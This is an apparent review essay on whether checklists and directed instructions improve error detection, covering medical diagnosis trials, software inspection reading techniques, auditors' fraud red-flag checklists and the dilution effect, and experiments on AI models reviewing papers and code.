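In a randomized trial at the University of Iowa, 14 doctors saw 100 patients. After examining a patient, the doctors in the checklist group named the diagnoses they were considering, then read aloud a list of, on average, 22 possible causes of the patient's main symptom. They considered 6.5 diagnoses per patient, compared with 3.4 in the group without lists. Their average error rate was 11.2%, versus 17.8%, but with so few doctors the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.46).

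Reading the lists can explain very little of that difference. Only one doctor changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after reading the list, and none changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one. If the doctors in the checklist group really were more accurate, they may have thought harder from the start because they knew a list was coming. They were considering 4.3 diagnoses per patient before they read it.

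A much larger trial tested Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, had four Swiss emergency departments alternate between periods with and without it. Signs of a possible diagnostic problem within 14 days, such as unscheduled medical care, a changed diagnosis or death, appeared in 18% of patients whether or not their doctors had the program (100 of 559 with it and 119 of 645 without).

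The measure was rough, since specialists who examined the records of a sample of patients with such signs found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in only 54%. Doctors in both groups also discussed every patient with a senior colleague, who may have caught some of the errors the program would have caught. Still, the trial makes a large benefit in this setting unlikely. Hautz and colleagues note that many errors in emergency departments come from failing to collect the relevant information, which a longer list of possible diagnoses does not fix.

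### Should the list come before or after free thought?

Doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those hypotheses influence what they ask and how they interpret the answers. This is a reason to show them a checklist early. But an early checklist might displace an expert's own way of working, which is often faster and better than following someone else's steps.

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested early and late lists with 297 general practitioners and nine simulated patients. Some doctors saw a list, averaging 17 diagnoses, before they asked any questions. Others gave a diagnosis first and then saw the entries that their questions had not yet ruled out. Accuracy was 63% without a list and rose to 69% with the early list. With the late list it was 65%, which was not reliably different from having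 no list. The experiment supports early lists but doesn't establish that they are better than late ones, because the difference between the two was small enough to be chance.

An experiment with Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses, favored the opposite order. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, had 190 students, residents and practicing doctors list possible diagnoses for 16 written cases. The early group used the program when they knew only the patient's main complaint and basic details such as age. The late group used it after reading the full case. Early use added 2.3 diagnoses to the average list and late use added 0.9, but the late group's final lists more often included the correct diagnosis.

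The late group also wrote a list after reading the full case and before opening the program, which provides a comparison without software:

| Right diagnosis on the list after reading the full case | No software yet | Used software early | Used software late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practicing doctors | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Everyone | 21% | 25% | 30% |

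Students got nearly all of the benefit of using the program early. Practicing doctors who used it early did no better than those who had not yet used it. Late use helped everyone, though some of that improvement may have come from revising the list a second time.

The results of the two experiments may differ because the general practitioners in the late group had committed to a single diagnosis before seeing the suggestions, while the late users of Isabel were only adding to a list. People may be more willing to add a possibility than to give up a conclusion. Late users of Isabel could also give the program more information, and they spent 189 seconds with it, compared with 89 for early users. Their advantage may come from better suggestions and more time as well as from the order. Hautz and colleagues cite the Isabel experiment as support for early use, but the only advantage of early use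 was longer lists.

Sibbald and colleagues (2014) argue that timing is the main reason ECG checklists succeeded where the radiology checklist tested by Berbaum and colleagues did not. The ECG readers checked finished interpretations, while the radiologists used their list during the search. But Sibbald and colleagues' 2013 experiment weakens this explanation. When cardiology fellows knew from the outset that they would use the list, they made about 1.1 errors per ECG, compared with 1.6 when they worked in their usual way. They did this part last and with different ECGs, so practice or easier material may have contributed. Still, there was no sign that the list disrupted their expertise.

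Whether the reader can return to the evidence may matter more than the exact timing. In another trial, 191 internal medicine residents examined a simulator that reproduced the signs of heart disease, gave a diagnosis, and then checked it with a list. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 46% to 51%. All of the net improvement came from residents who could examine the simulator again while using the list, of whom ten changed to the right diagnosis and one to a wrong one. Among those who could not, two changed in each direction. A checklist that has reviewers re-examine the work is therefore more useful than one they fill in from memory.

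None of these timing experiments compared lists that included the right answer with lists that omitted it, so they are not direct evidence of which order protects findings that are not on the list. The indirect evidence favors thinking freely before opening the list. Only 3 of the 191 residents abandoned a correct diagnosis or otherwise changed to a wrong one after checking, and none of the doctors in Iowa gave up a correct diagnosis. But the easy cases in the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues suggest that people can still talk themselves out of a right answer. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down their findings before they open the list and withdrawing one only if they can give a reason.

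## Do software reviewers find more defects with a checklist?

Unlike a doctor choosing a diagnosis, a software reviewer can report every flaw they find. Checklists have rarely beaten unguided reading. Researchers have also compared checklists with other forms of directed review, and step-by-step procedures have done better in most experiments.

Much of this work concerns software inspection, a formal kind of review that Michael Fagan described in 1976. Inspectors usually read a document alone, then meet to pool the defects (also called faults) they have found, and the author fixes them. The document can be code, a design, or a requirements specification, which is written before the program and states what it must do.

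Inspectors can read a document in several ways. In ad hoc reading, they rely on their own experience, as in open-ended review. In checklist reading, they answer a list of questions about the document. In scenario-based reading, each inspector follows a procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of defect, and team members usually get different scenarios. In perspective-based reading, each inspector takes the point of view of someone who will depend on the document, such as a tester, a designer or a user.

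### Checklists against ad hoc reading

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared ad hoc reading, a checklist and scenarios. Forty-eight graduate students worked in teams of three, and each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors a steam generator's water level and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 defects in the first document and 26 in the second. All of these were in the originals or introduced by accident during editing, rather than planted for the study.

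Every student had two hours to read and received a classification of defects, with categories such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Ad hoc readers got only this classification, while checklist readers also got detailed questions drawn from industrial checklists. In the scenario teams, one member had a procedure for finding inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

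Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

| Average share of known defects found by a team | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level system | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level system | 24% | 17% | 43% |
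| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The checklist teams found the smallest share of defects in all four comparisons. Among students, the difference between the checklist and ad hoc reading could have been due to chance. Among professionals, ad hoc reading was significantly better, although the paper concludes only that the checklist was "no more effective". The result for professionals is tentative because each of their averages comes from two inspections and only three teams used each method.

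With every method, the professionals also found fewer defects than the students. One reason may be that most of each specification was written in a formal notation, and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

These totals combine defects that the checklist covered with defects that it did not. The checklist covered most of the defects that ad hoc readers were asked to find. Checklist readers may have neglected the rest, or they may have spent time on questions that did not help them. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

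Other comparisons have been slightly more favorable to checklists. Braz and colleagues describe one in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects than ad hoc readers and raised half as many false alarms. Two other experiments, one on requirements and one with students working remotely, found no significant difference.

The comparison group may explain some of the disappointing results. Porter and colleagues' ad hoc readers had no checklist, but they had the classification, so they already knew what kinds of defect to look for. The developers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security issues did about as well as those who also had a checklist. A broad description of what counts as a defect may provide much of the benefit of a checklist.

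### What scenario readers found outside their scenarios

Porter and colleagues found no sign that a narrow task made students miss defects outside it. Scenario readers, who were each assigned a class of defects, detected more of those defects than ad hoc or checklist readers did and were no less effective at detecting the rest. The gain, *g*, was positive, and any loss, *l*, was too small to detect.

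The team totals support this finding. Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios addressed fewer than half of the defects, but the averages for student scenario teams add up to about 36 of the 68 defects in the two documents, or 52%. To reach that total, the teams would have had to find some defects that the scenarios didn't address.

A modest loss of detections outside a reader's scenario is still possible. Ad hoc teams of three students found well under half of the defects, and an individual reader would usually find fewer than a team, so there were few such detections to lose. Porter and Votta reported only team totals for the professionals, so their results cannot be used to check this again.

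The radiologists who missed the breast mass had a narrower task than the scenario readers, which may explain the contrast. The scenario readers had a form for recording any potential defect and two hours to review a document of 24 or 31 pages.

Replications give mixed support to the claim that reviewers find more defects in total with scenarios. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports that a student experiment by Miller, Wood and Roper (1998) also favored scenarios, while two others did not. The researchers who ran those two said that their students knew too little about the subject and had too many new things to learn at once. A meta-analysis of five experiments, including the one with professionals, favored scenarios overall, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain.

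In a study by Cheng and Jeffery, students given scenarios to guide their review found fewer defects on average than ad hoc readers. The scenarios were built around the elements used to measure a program's size, such as its inputs and files. Cheng and Jeffery attributed the result to differences in experience between the groups, so it is unclear whether the scenarios did any harm.

An earlier experiment that Spadini and colleagues describe provides better evidence of a loss. Some reviewers read the tests that came with a code change before reading the code. They found more defects in the tests and the same number in the code, but reported fewer maintainability problems, which make code harder to understand or change later. Changing the reading order alone seems to have drawn attention away from maintainability problems.

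### Questions and procedures

Checklists often include questions without a method for answering them. For example, a checklist used by Laitenberger and colleagues included the question "Are all constants used correctly?" A reader could answer yes after careful work or after a glance, and no one could tell which from the answer. Laitenberger and colleagues also object that checklists usually reflect past defects, so readers may overlook new kinds, and that asking every reader to check everything can overwhelm them with detail.

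A procedure makes the reader produce something. Laitenberger and colleagues tested this approach with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, in three runs of 20. Each developer inspected one piece of C code with a one-page checklist of 27 questions and another from one of two perspectives:

- Code analysts drew a diagram of which functions called which. Starting with functions that called no others, they wrote down what each one did and compared their description with the specification.
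- Testers drew the same diagram, wrote test cases for each function, and worked through the code by hand to see whether it would give the right result.

Each perspective also came with four or five questions to answer while reading. An experienced developer, in some cases the code's author, had planted defects of the kind that testing usually uncovers. The researchers then formed pairs with one developer from each perspective and counted the defects that at least one of the two had found while reading alone.

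Pairs found more defects with the perspectives than with the checklist in all three runs. The reported effect sizes imply gains of roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, although the result for the second run was weak (*p* = 0.10). Extra time may explain part of the benefit. Developers spent longer reading from a perspective than with the checklist in the first run (an average of 146 minutes, compared with 115) and the second (133, compared with 119). But in the third run, which had the largest gain, they spent less time with the perspectives (151 minutes, compared with 168).

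The experiment had no ad hoc group, so it does not show whether reviewing with a checklist was better than reviewing without one. It also took place during a training course, and the researchers could not assign developers to groups at random. To compensate, they had every developer use both methods and varied which came first.

*An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) found a similar advantage with 18 practitioners who inspected design diagrams. Teams using perspectives found 58% of the defects on average, 41% more than teams using a checklist. This implies that the checklist teams found about 41% of the defects.

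Unlike a checklist, a perspective narrows the reader's task, prescribes work to do, and gives teammates different jobs. These experiments don't show how much each difference contributed to the results. Dividing the work probably doesn't explain everything, because Porter and colleagues' scenario readers were better at finding their assigned defects even as individuals. Naming a role without a procedure may not be enough either, since it made little difference to the AI model that Ulesov and colleagues tested.

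The work a procedure requires can help in two ways. Many of the Bosch developers reported that they understood the code better after reading it from a perspective. Their diagrams, descriptions and test cases also let the researchers check that they had followed the instructions, which ticks on a checklist would not have done. However, when asked which method was easiest to use, 34 of the 60 developers chose the checklist and 11 chose the perspectives.

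### How teammates can cover each other's gaps

Giving reviewers different assignments can help a team even if it makes each reviewer worse overall. Laitenberger and colleagues show this with a simple probability model of two readers who work independently.

Suppose two readers use the same checklist and each has a 50% chance of finding any given defect. Together they miss 25% of the defects (0.5 × 0.5) and find 75%. Now suppose each reader instead has a perspective that covers a different half of the defects, and finds 80% of the defects in that half but only 12% of the others. For any given defect, one reader has a 20% chance of missing it and the other has an 88% chance, so together they miss 17.6% (0.2 × 0.88) and find 82.4%.

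| Share of defects found | Shared checklist | Different perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 50% | 46% |
| Two readers, when one perspective or the other covers every defect | 75% | 82% |
| Two readers, for defects that neither perspective covers | 75% | 23% |

If *p* is a reader's chance of finding a defect with the shared checklist, and *g* and *l* are the gain and loss from switching to a perspective, then different perspectives find more when

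(1 − *p* − *g*) × (1 − *p* + *l*) < (1 − *p*)².

In the example, *g* is 30 points and *l* is 38. A single reader would need a perspective that covered at least 56% of the defects to break even, and each perspective covers only half. The pair still does better because each reader is strong where the other is weak. Even if each reader found nothing outside their own half, the pair would find 80% of the defects.

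This protection depends on the model's assumption that the two perspectives together cover every defect. When a defect falls outside both perspectives, both readers are distracted from it, and the pair finds only 23% of such defects (last row of the table). With these numbers, the advantage over a shared checklist disappears once about 12% of defects fall outside both perspectives. Teams therefore need assignments that together cover nearly every defect, unless distraction reduces detection as little as it seemed to for Porter and colleagues' scenario readers.

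At Bosch, the two perspectives left no obvious gap in coverage. Between them, the developers using a perspective found every known defect in three of the six pieces of code and missed only one defect in the other three. But the known defects were only those that someone had planted or an inspector had reported, so a defect that was neither planted nor noticed would not have counted as a miss.

In the model, two reviewers with different assignments can find most of the defects even though their findings overlap more than they would with a shared checklist. If each reader found 80% of the defects in their own half and 46% in the other, both would find the same defect 37% of the time, up from 25% with the shared checklist, and together they would find 89% of all defects. Overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean wasted effort, although researchers had argued that different assignments work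 because teammates stop finding the same defects.

Reviewers can divide up the reading without holding a meeting. In the experiment with professionals, teams found an average of 5% of the known defects for the first time in meetings but lost 6.7% that someone had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that teammates may have talked a reader out of a real defect, or that the reader could no longer reconstruct it. A team can avoid these losses by keeping everyone's written findings until someone has checked them.

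### Code review today

Most organizations have replaced formal inspections with a lighter process in which a programmer submits a change and colleagues comment on it in an online tool when they have time. Reviewers usually have no set method for reading the change, and results from formal inspections may not apply to this kind of review.

The security checklists that Braz and colleagues tested were closer to the Bosch checklist than to the Bosch perspectives. Developers marked each item yes, no or irrelevant, and the software warned them if they left any unanswered. Of the 76 developers with a checklist, 32 said it had helped. One had overlooked the data going into the log file, then read the relevant item and went back to look. Others said they already knew MD5 was unsafe, or that they read the checklist only after finishing the review. Some did not know enough to recognize the problem,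 even when a checklist item pointed to it.

These different experiences could cancel out, but the experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its regression estimates imply that adding the tailored checklist to the security instruction could have more than halved the odds of finding either flaw, or more than tripled them. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish, and those who finished with a checklist may have been unusually diligent. That would tend to make the checklists look better than they were, so dropout cannot explain why they failed to help.

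In modern code review, one reviewer's comments can also direct the next reviewer's attention. Spadini and colleagues found that an existing comment sometimes helped reviewers and caused no detectable distraction. They had expected it to cause problems, and in a separate psychological test, about 70% of their developers were indeed prone to availability bias, the tendency to rely too much on whatever comes easily to mind.

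Spadini and colleagues suggest that open discussion could be more effective than separate reviews. Their experiment does not establish this, because it compared individual reviewers who saw a comment with those who didn't, and never combined the findings of several reviewers. Reviewers working separately might each start from a different place and find more defects between them. A team could get some of the benefits of both approaches by hiding comments until everyone has submitted a first review, then letting reviewers look again with the comments visible.

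Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) asked 70 developers to review three code changes with no guidance, a checklist, or a guided checklist. The guided version used a tool that led developers through the review step by step and showed only items relevant to the code they were reviewing. The researchers fixed the design before collecting data, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterward.

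The guided version did not make reviewers more efficient on complex changes. Wurzel Gonçalves told the research magazine Horizons that the guided version "limits the individual approach", and that reviewers did better when they could find their own way through the code with a simple checklist. The participants had little experience with code review, so the result may not apply to experts.

This seems to conflict with the success of the Bosch perspectives, which also gave readers a starting point. But the Bosch developers were trained in each method before using it and spent more than two hours on each piece of code. They also had to work out what the code did, whereas a reviewer can follow a tool from one question to the next without understanding the code.

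## Do fraud checklists make auditors better at spotting fraud?

Software reviewers mostly look for unintentional mistakes, while auditors also have to consider deception. Early in an audit, auditors rate the risk that a company's accounts are fraudulent and plan their tests accordingly. Accounting firms often give them a list of warning signs, or red flags, taken from auditing standards. Typical entries are heavy debt, bonuses tied to aggressive sales goals, and control of the company by one person or a small group.

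A red flag such as heavy debt suggests fraud but doesn't prove it, since many honest companies also have heavy debts. An auditor can therefore tick every item correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Checklists may lead auditors to overlook unlisted signs, as in other fields, and also to misjudge listed ones.

Fraud is rare, which makes red flags hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies commit fraud, and a red flag appears at 80% of those companies and 20% of the honest ones. The flag then appears at 8 fraudulent companies and 198 honest ones, so about 96% of the companies that show it are honest. Most auditors also have little or no direct experience with fraud, according to *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?* (2012).

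Managers who commit fraud can read the published standards and avoid the signs auditors are known to check. Brazel, Jones and Lian surveyed 30 audit professionals and tested the comparisons these auditors used against 429 confirmed US frauds from 1994 to 2014. According to NC State's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*, the two most common comparisons used only the company's own financial statements, such as this year's revenue against last year's, and neither was a good indicator of fraud. The best indicator was revenue growth far above that of the company's industry. Auditors used this comparison less often, though managers can falsify their own company's figures much more easily than a whole industry's.

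### Lower ratings for fraudulent companies

Pincus (1989), in *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud*, compared auditors who used a questionnaire listing warning signs of fraud with auditors who did not. For a company with honest accounts, the questionnaire did not significantly change the auditors' ratings of fraud risk. For a company with fraudulent accounts, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those without it. The questionnaire seems to have made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart, since a general shift toward leniency should have lowered both ratings.

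Asare and Wright (2004) found a similar effect in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*. They gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had prosecuted. Auditors with a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without one. The study didn't include an honest company for comparison, so the auditors with the checklist may have been less suspicious in general.

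The same experiment tested a standard audit program, which is a ready-made list of tests. Auditors who started with this program planned less effective fraud tests than those who started without one, judged against a benchmark approved by a panel of experts. Auditors who rated the fraud risk higher did not plan better tests either, though they were more willing to consult a fraud specialist. A more accurate risk rating may therefore help mainly by leading auditors to bring in a specialist who knows how to respond.

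Wood (2012), in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, describes two explanations that Pincus offered for the lower ratings. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant signs, much as radiologists who look only for nodules miss other things. They may also have given good, neutral and bad signs equal weight, while auditors without it concentrated on the bad ones. Adding more signs to the list would not fix this second problem, which is one of judgment.

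### Signs the list leaves out

The design of a list can affect how much its users miss. Poh Sun Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, compared two versions of a computerized aid for assessing internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. The more restrictive version forced users to adapt how they worked to the program. Its users were less able to identify problems the aid did not mention.

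This is fairly direct evidence that a rigid list can increase the loss, *l*. It also fits Wurzel Gonçalves's complaint that the guided code-review tool limited how reviewers worked. But comparing two aids does not show how either compares with open-ended review, and a loose list might cause little or no loss.

*Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments* (Jean-Lin Seow, 2009) tested people with and without a checklist. The participants were 107 people in Singapore, nearly all of them company directors, and 119 final-year accounting students. They read about a fictional company with six warning signs of fraud. About half of each group received a checklist that named only three of those signs, along with three that the company did not have. The researcher told participants that the list was not exhaustive.

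Students with average technical knowledge identified about 2.4 of the six signs without the list and 3.1 with it. The list helped students who knew less but made no detectable difference for those who knew more. Directors identified about 2.9 signs without the list and 2.8 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The published totals combine on-list and off-list signs, but the difference between *g* and *l* can still be calculated from them. There were three signs of each kind, so the change in the total equals 3 × *g* − 3 × *l*. For the average student, the total rose by about 0.62 signs, so the gain exceeded the loss by about 21 percentage points. For the directors, the gain and loss were nearly equal. The list may have had no effect on them, or it may have helped them find more of the listed signs but made them miss more of the others.

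### When irrelevant facts weaken the telling ones

An auditor who notices every sign of fraud still has to judge what the signs mean together. Irrelevant information can distort this judgment by weakening the influence of relevant information, which is called the dilution effect. For example, an auditor worried about a company's aggressive sales goals might become less worried after learning that it recycles its waste, although the recycling has nothing to do with fraud.

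Probability theory does not allow this. Each fact should multiply the odds of fraud by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the fact occurs at fraudulent companies than at honest ones:

odds after the facts = odds before × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂ × …

An irrelevant fact is equally common at fraudulent and honest companies, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of fraud stay the same. But people may instead judge how closely a company resembles their picture of a fraudulent one. Every fact that doesn't fit the picture then makes the company look less suspicious.

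Averaging produces the same mistake. Nine audit partners and managers rated the effect of various facts on fraud risk for Wood, on a scale from −5 to +5. Pay tied to aggressive sales goals scored 3.4, and control by a small group scored 3.3. Adding six irrelevant facts with scores of zero leaves the total at 6.7 but cuts the average from 3.35 to 0.84.

Dilution, rather than blindness, could explain what Pincus found. A longer list should help if auditors overlook signs that aren't on it, but it could make matters worse if extra information leads them to give less weight to the signs that do point to fraud.

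Wood tested whether a checklist increases dilution. In the study, 140 audit seniors, who supervise the staff on an audit, rated the fraud risk at a textbook publisher. They came from the four largest accounting firms, and some first received a checklist of 19 red flags to mark present or absent. In the higher-risk version of the company, managers' pay depended on fairly aggressive sales goals, and the four executives on the board all belonged to the chief executive's family. The checklist covered these main signs with items for aggressive sales goals and control by a small group. Some auditors also read six irrelevant facts, including that the company had cut one of its 11 holidays.

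| Average fraud risk rating (0 to 9) | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk company, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 | −0.24 |
| Lower-risk company, checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 | −0.76 |
| Higher-risk company, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 | +0.53 |
| Higher-risk company, checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 | −0.50 |

On average across the two companies, the irrelevant facts lowered ratings by 0.63 points among auditors with the checklist and raised them by 0.15 points among those without it. Wood concludes that the checklist increased dilution. The evidence is weak, because the reported *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08. In addition, about half of the difference between the two groups' changes for the higher-risk company comes from the rise in ratings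 among auditors without a checklist, which dilution cannot explain.

The ratings do not support Wood's further conclusion that the checklist impaired judgment. When the case included irrelevant facts, auditors with and without the checklist gave the higher-risk company almost the same rating, but those with the checklist rated the two companies further apart, by 1.68 points compared with 1.23. When the case included only relevant facts, the gap was 1.42 points with the checklist and 0.46 without it. Each group had only 15 to 20 auditors, so chance could explain the checklist's apparent advantage.

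Jean-Lin Seow's experiment produced much more dilution. After their first rating, participants read four more irrelevant facts, most of them flattering, such as the company's regular donations to charity. The directors' average rating fell from 5.5 to 3.6 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the students' fell from 6.8 to 4.6. The checklist had no detectable direct effect on the size of the fall. Weak evidence suggested that more knowledgeable directors counted more irrelevant facts as relevant when they had the list. People who counted more of these facts as relevant lowered their ratings further.

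The way the researcher asked the question may have caused some of this fall. People who are given new information and asked to reconsider an answer may assume that the information matters. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, doubt that this explains dilution among auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. Wood's experiment was less open to this problem because each auditor gave only one rating. Auditors without a checklist showed no reliable dilution in that experiment.

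Earlier experiments did find dilution among auditors without checklists, beginning with Hackenbrack (1992). Glover (1997) found that time pressure reduced it, while Shelton (1999) found it among audit seniors but not among partners and experienced managers. Eilifsen and colleagues reduced dilution by having auditors judge fraud risk as a frequency, such as a number of companies, instead of as a probability. This worked best against irrelevant facts that made the company look good, which managers hiding fraud are likely to supply.

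Irrelevant items on the checklist itself may be less harmful. In *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance*, practicing auditors completed internal control questionnaires with either few or many irrelevant questions, and the number did not affect their accuracy. Questionnaires that directed auditors' search made them more accurate at evaluating controls but less accurate at judging the overall strength of the system and recommending further tests. A checklist can therefore help auditors answer its questions but worsen their final judgment, and dilution by irrelevant items need not be the cause.

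One possible reason is that a mostly clean list reassures auditors. An auditor who ticks four of Wood's 19 red flags also marks 15 as absent, and may take those 15 as evidence of honesty. They are weak evidence at best, since a company can commit fraud without showing most of the signs. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

### Stories and wider models of fraud

A story can show how warning signs fit together. *Fraud Risk Assessment* (Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two experiments, published in 2018, that compared a traditional checklist with a one-page story of a fraud from an SEC enforcement document. The story helped novices organize their knowledge more like experts and improved experienced auditors' risk assessments. One of the four largest accounting firms changed its fraud training as a result.

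The story's advantage may come from connecting a motive, an opportunity and a method, which a checklist lists separately. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations* supports this idea. In that experiment, auditors identified more fraud risks when prompts made them link red flags and unusual figures to what managers were trying to achieve. But someone who has just read a story about invented sales may look mainly for those, so a full test would include a company committing a different kind of fraud.

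Auditing standards rely on the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalization, the excuse people make to themselves. The "fraud diamond" adds a fourth factor, capability, which covers the skills and traits needed to carry out a fraud. In *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors’ fraud risk judgments* (2015), 89 auditors assessed a case in which the chief executive posed either a high or a low risk. Auditors using the diamond gave higher risk ratings than those using the triangle. This may only reflect a lower threshold for suspicion, unless the diamond also widened the gap between ratings of the high-risk and low-risk versions.

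### The case for keeping checklists

Accounting firms have reasons to use checklists even if checklists do not improve the final fraud risk rating. A common list makes different auditors' work more consistent, and the completed form records which signs of fraud an auditor considered. Checklists can also help people with little knowledge, as one helped the weaker students in Jean-Lin Seow's experiment. In *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise*, students who used an aid organized around experts' knowledge gave fraud risk ratings closer to experts' ratings than did students whose aid lacked that structure.

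Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that critics have mostly shown the weakness of one way of using a checklist. In the experiments they reviewed, individual auditors often worked through a generic list and then used their own judgment to combine the warning signs. Boritz and Timoshenko recommend tailoring the list to the client and task, and combining the answers with a formal model. These are proposals for making checklists more effective than existing research implies, and they still need testing.

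Tailoring may achieve little by itself, since tailored questions added no detectable benefit in Braz and colleagues' security experiment. A formula controls more directly how much each sign counts. It can give a strong sign a large weight and an irrelevant one a weight of zero, however many irrelevant facts the auditor reads. But any sign left out of the formula also gets a weight of zero, so an auditor who notices one needs a way to override the result.

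Wood suggests another arrangement, in which a senior auditor completes the checklist and a manager makes the initial risk assessment. This would give the final judgment to someone more experienced, who Shelton's results suggest is less prone to dilution. However, a manager who sees only the completed form won't know about signs that were not on it, so the senior auditor would also need to pass on the underlying evidence and anything else that seemed suspicious.

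## Does telling an AI reviewer what to look for raise what it finds?

Fraud checklists sometimes did not improve auditors' judgments of fraud risk. AI reviewers usually find more flaws when told what to check, but they still miss many and may raise more false alarms. It is also often unclear how much of the gain comes from naming particular flaws, because some may come from a general instruction to look for errors or from permission to report more of them.

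### Errors planted in research papers

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference and had two AI models review them. Some errors made a number in the abstract contradict the results, some reversed a conclusion, and others misdescribed a figure. Alharbi left evidence against each error elsewhere in the paper. Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, can read figures as well as text, and anyone can download them.

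For some reviews, the models received an ordinary request for a score, strengths and weaknesses. For others, Alharbi added three checks: compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that each figure or table matches its description in the text. An error counted as detected only if the review identified where it was and what was wrong.

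| Planted errors found | Ordinary request | With named checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |
| Overall | 12.1% | 22.2% |

The named checks nearly doubled the detection rate, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. This was partly because neither model could reliably catch errors by comparing the text with a figure, which was one of the checks. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

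Some of the gain in Alharbi's experiment may have come from asking for errors at all, since an ordinary peer review serves other purposes too. Alharbi did not test a general request for errors without the named checks, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment in which Liu and Shah (2023) planted one error in each of 13 papers. GPT-4 struggled to find them when asked to review the papers but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. A general instruction also produced nearly all of the improvement among the developers Braz and colleagues studied.

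Even when told to find errors, models can miss most of them. Xi and colleagues had AI models insert errors that undermined the central claims of published machine-learning papers, producing 713 test cases. They then asked five leading models to find errors and rank the passages most likely to contain one. GPT-5 did best, ranking the planted error among its top three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst on the longer lists, scored 15.7% and 19.8%.

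GPT-5's detection rate doubled when the researchers counted more of its guesses. A fair comparison of two instructions must therefore let reviewers report the same number of flaws under each.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Current models probably miss fewer errors. They may also gain less from a list, because they would find more of the listed errors without it.

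An AI reviewer can also decide what to check as it reads. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a system that keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve, and uses it to choose which part of the paper to read next. The system reported 27% of the logical errors planted in 115 papers, compared with 21% for the best competing system, which used a much larger model. Training specifically for reviewing gave it an advantage, but a competitor with the same underlying model, training stages and reward functions reported only 17%, so the design probably helped too. None of the systems had a list of the kinds of error planted, so it is unclear whether such a list would have worked better than deciding what to check while reading.

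### Broad categories in security review

In *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024) asked AI models to review 534 files of real code in which human reviewers had found a security defect. One version of the prompt listed the ten broadest categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalog of software weaknesses. These categories include "Improper Access Control" and "Incorrect Calculation".

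The researchers read each answer and judged whether it identified the known defect or at least pointed toward it. The table gives the results for the two best models. The middle row is 100% minus the other two.

| Answer | GPT-4, no list | GPT-4, list | DeepSeek-R1, no list | DeepSeek-R1, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed to the known defect | 8.5% | 12.9% | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| Reported only other defects | 33.6% | 46.0% | 55.3% | 62.5% |
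| Reported nothing useful | 57.9% | 41.1% | 32.8% | 26.6% |

The list helped GPT-4 and the four weaker models in the study, whereas simply telling GPT-4 to use CWE as a reference barely changed its detection rate (8.9%). DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did slightly worse with the list, but the difference was about five of 503 files and could easily be chance.

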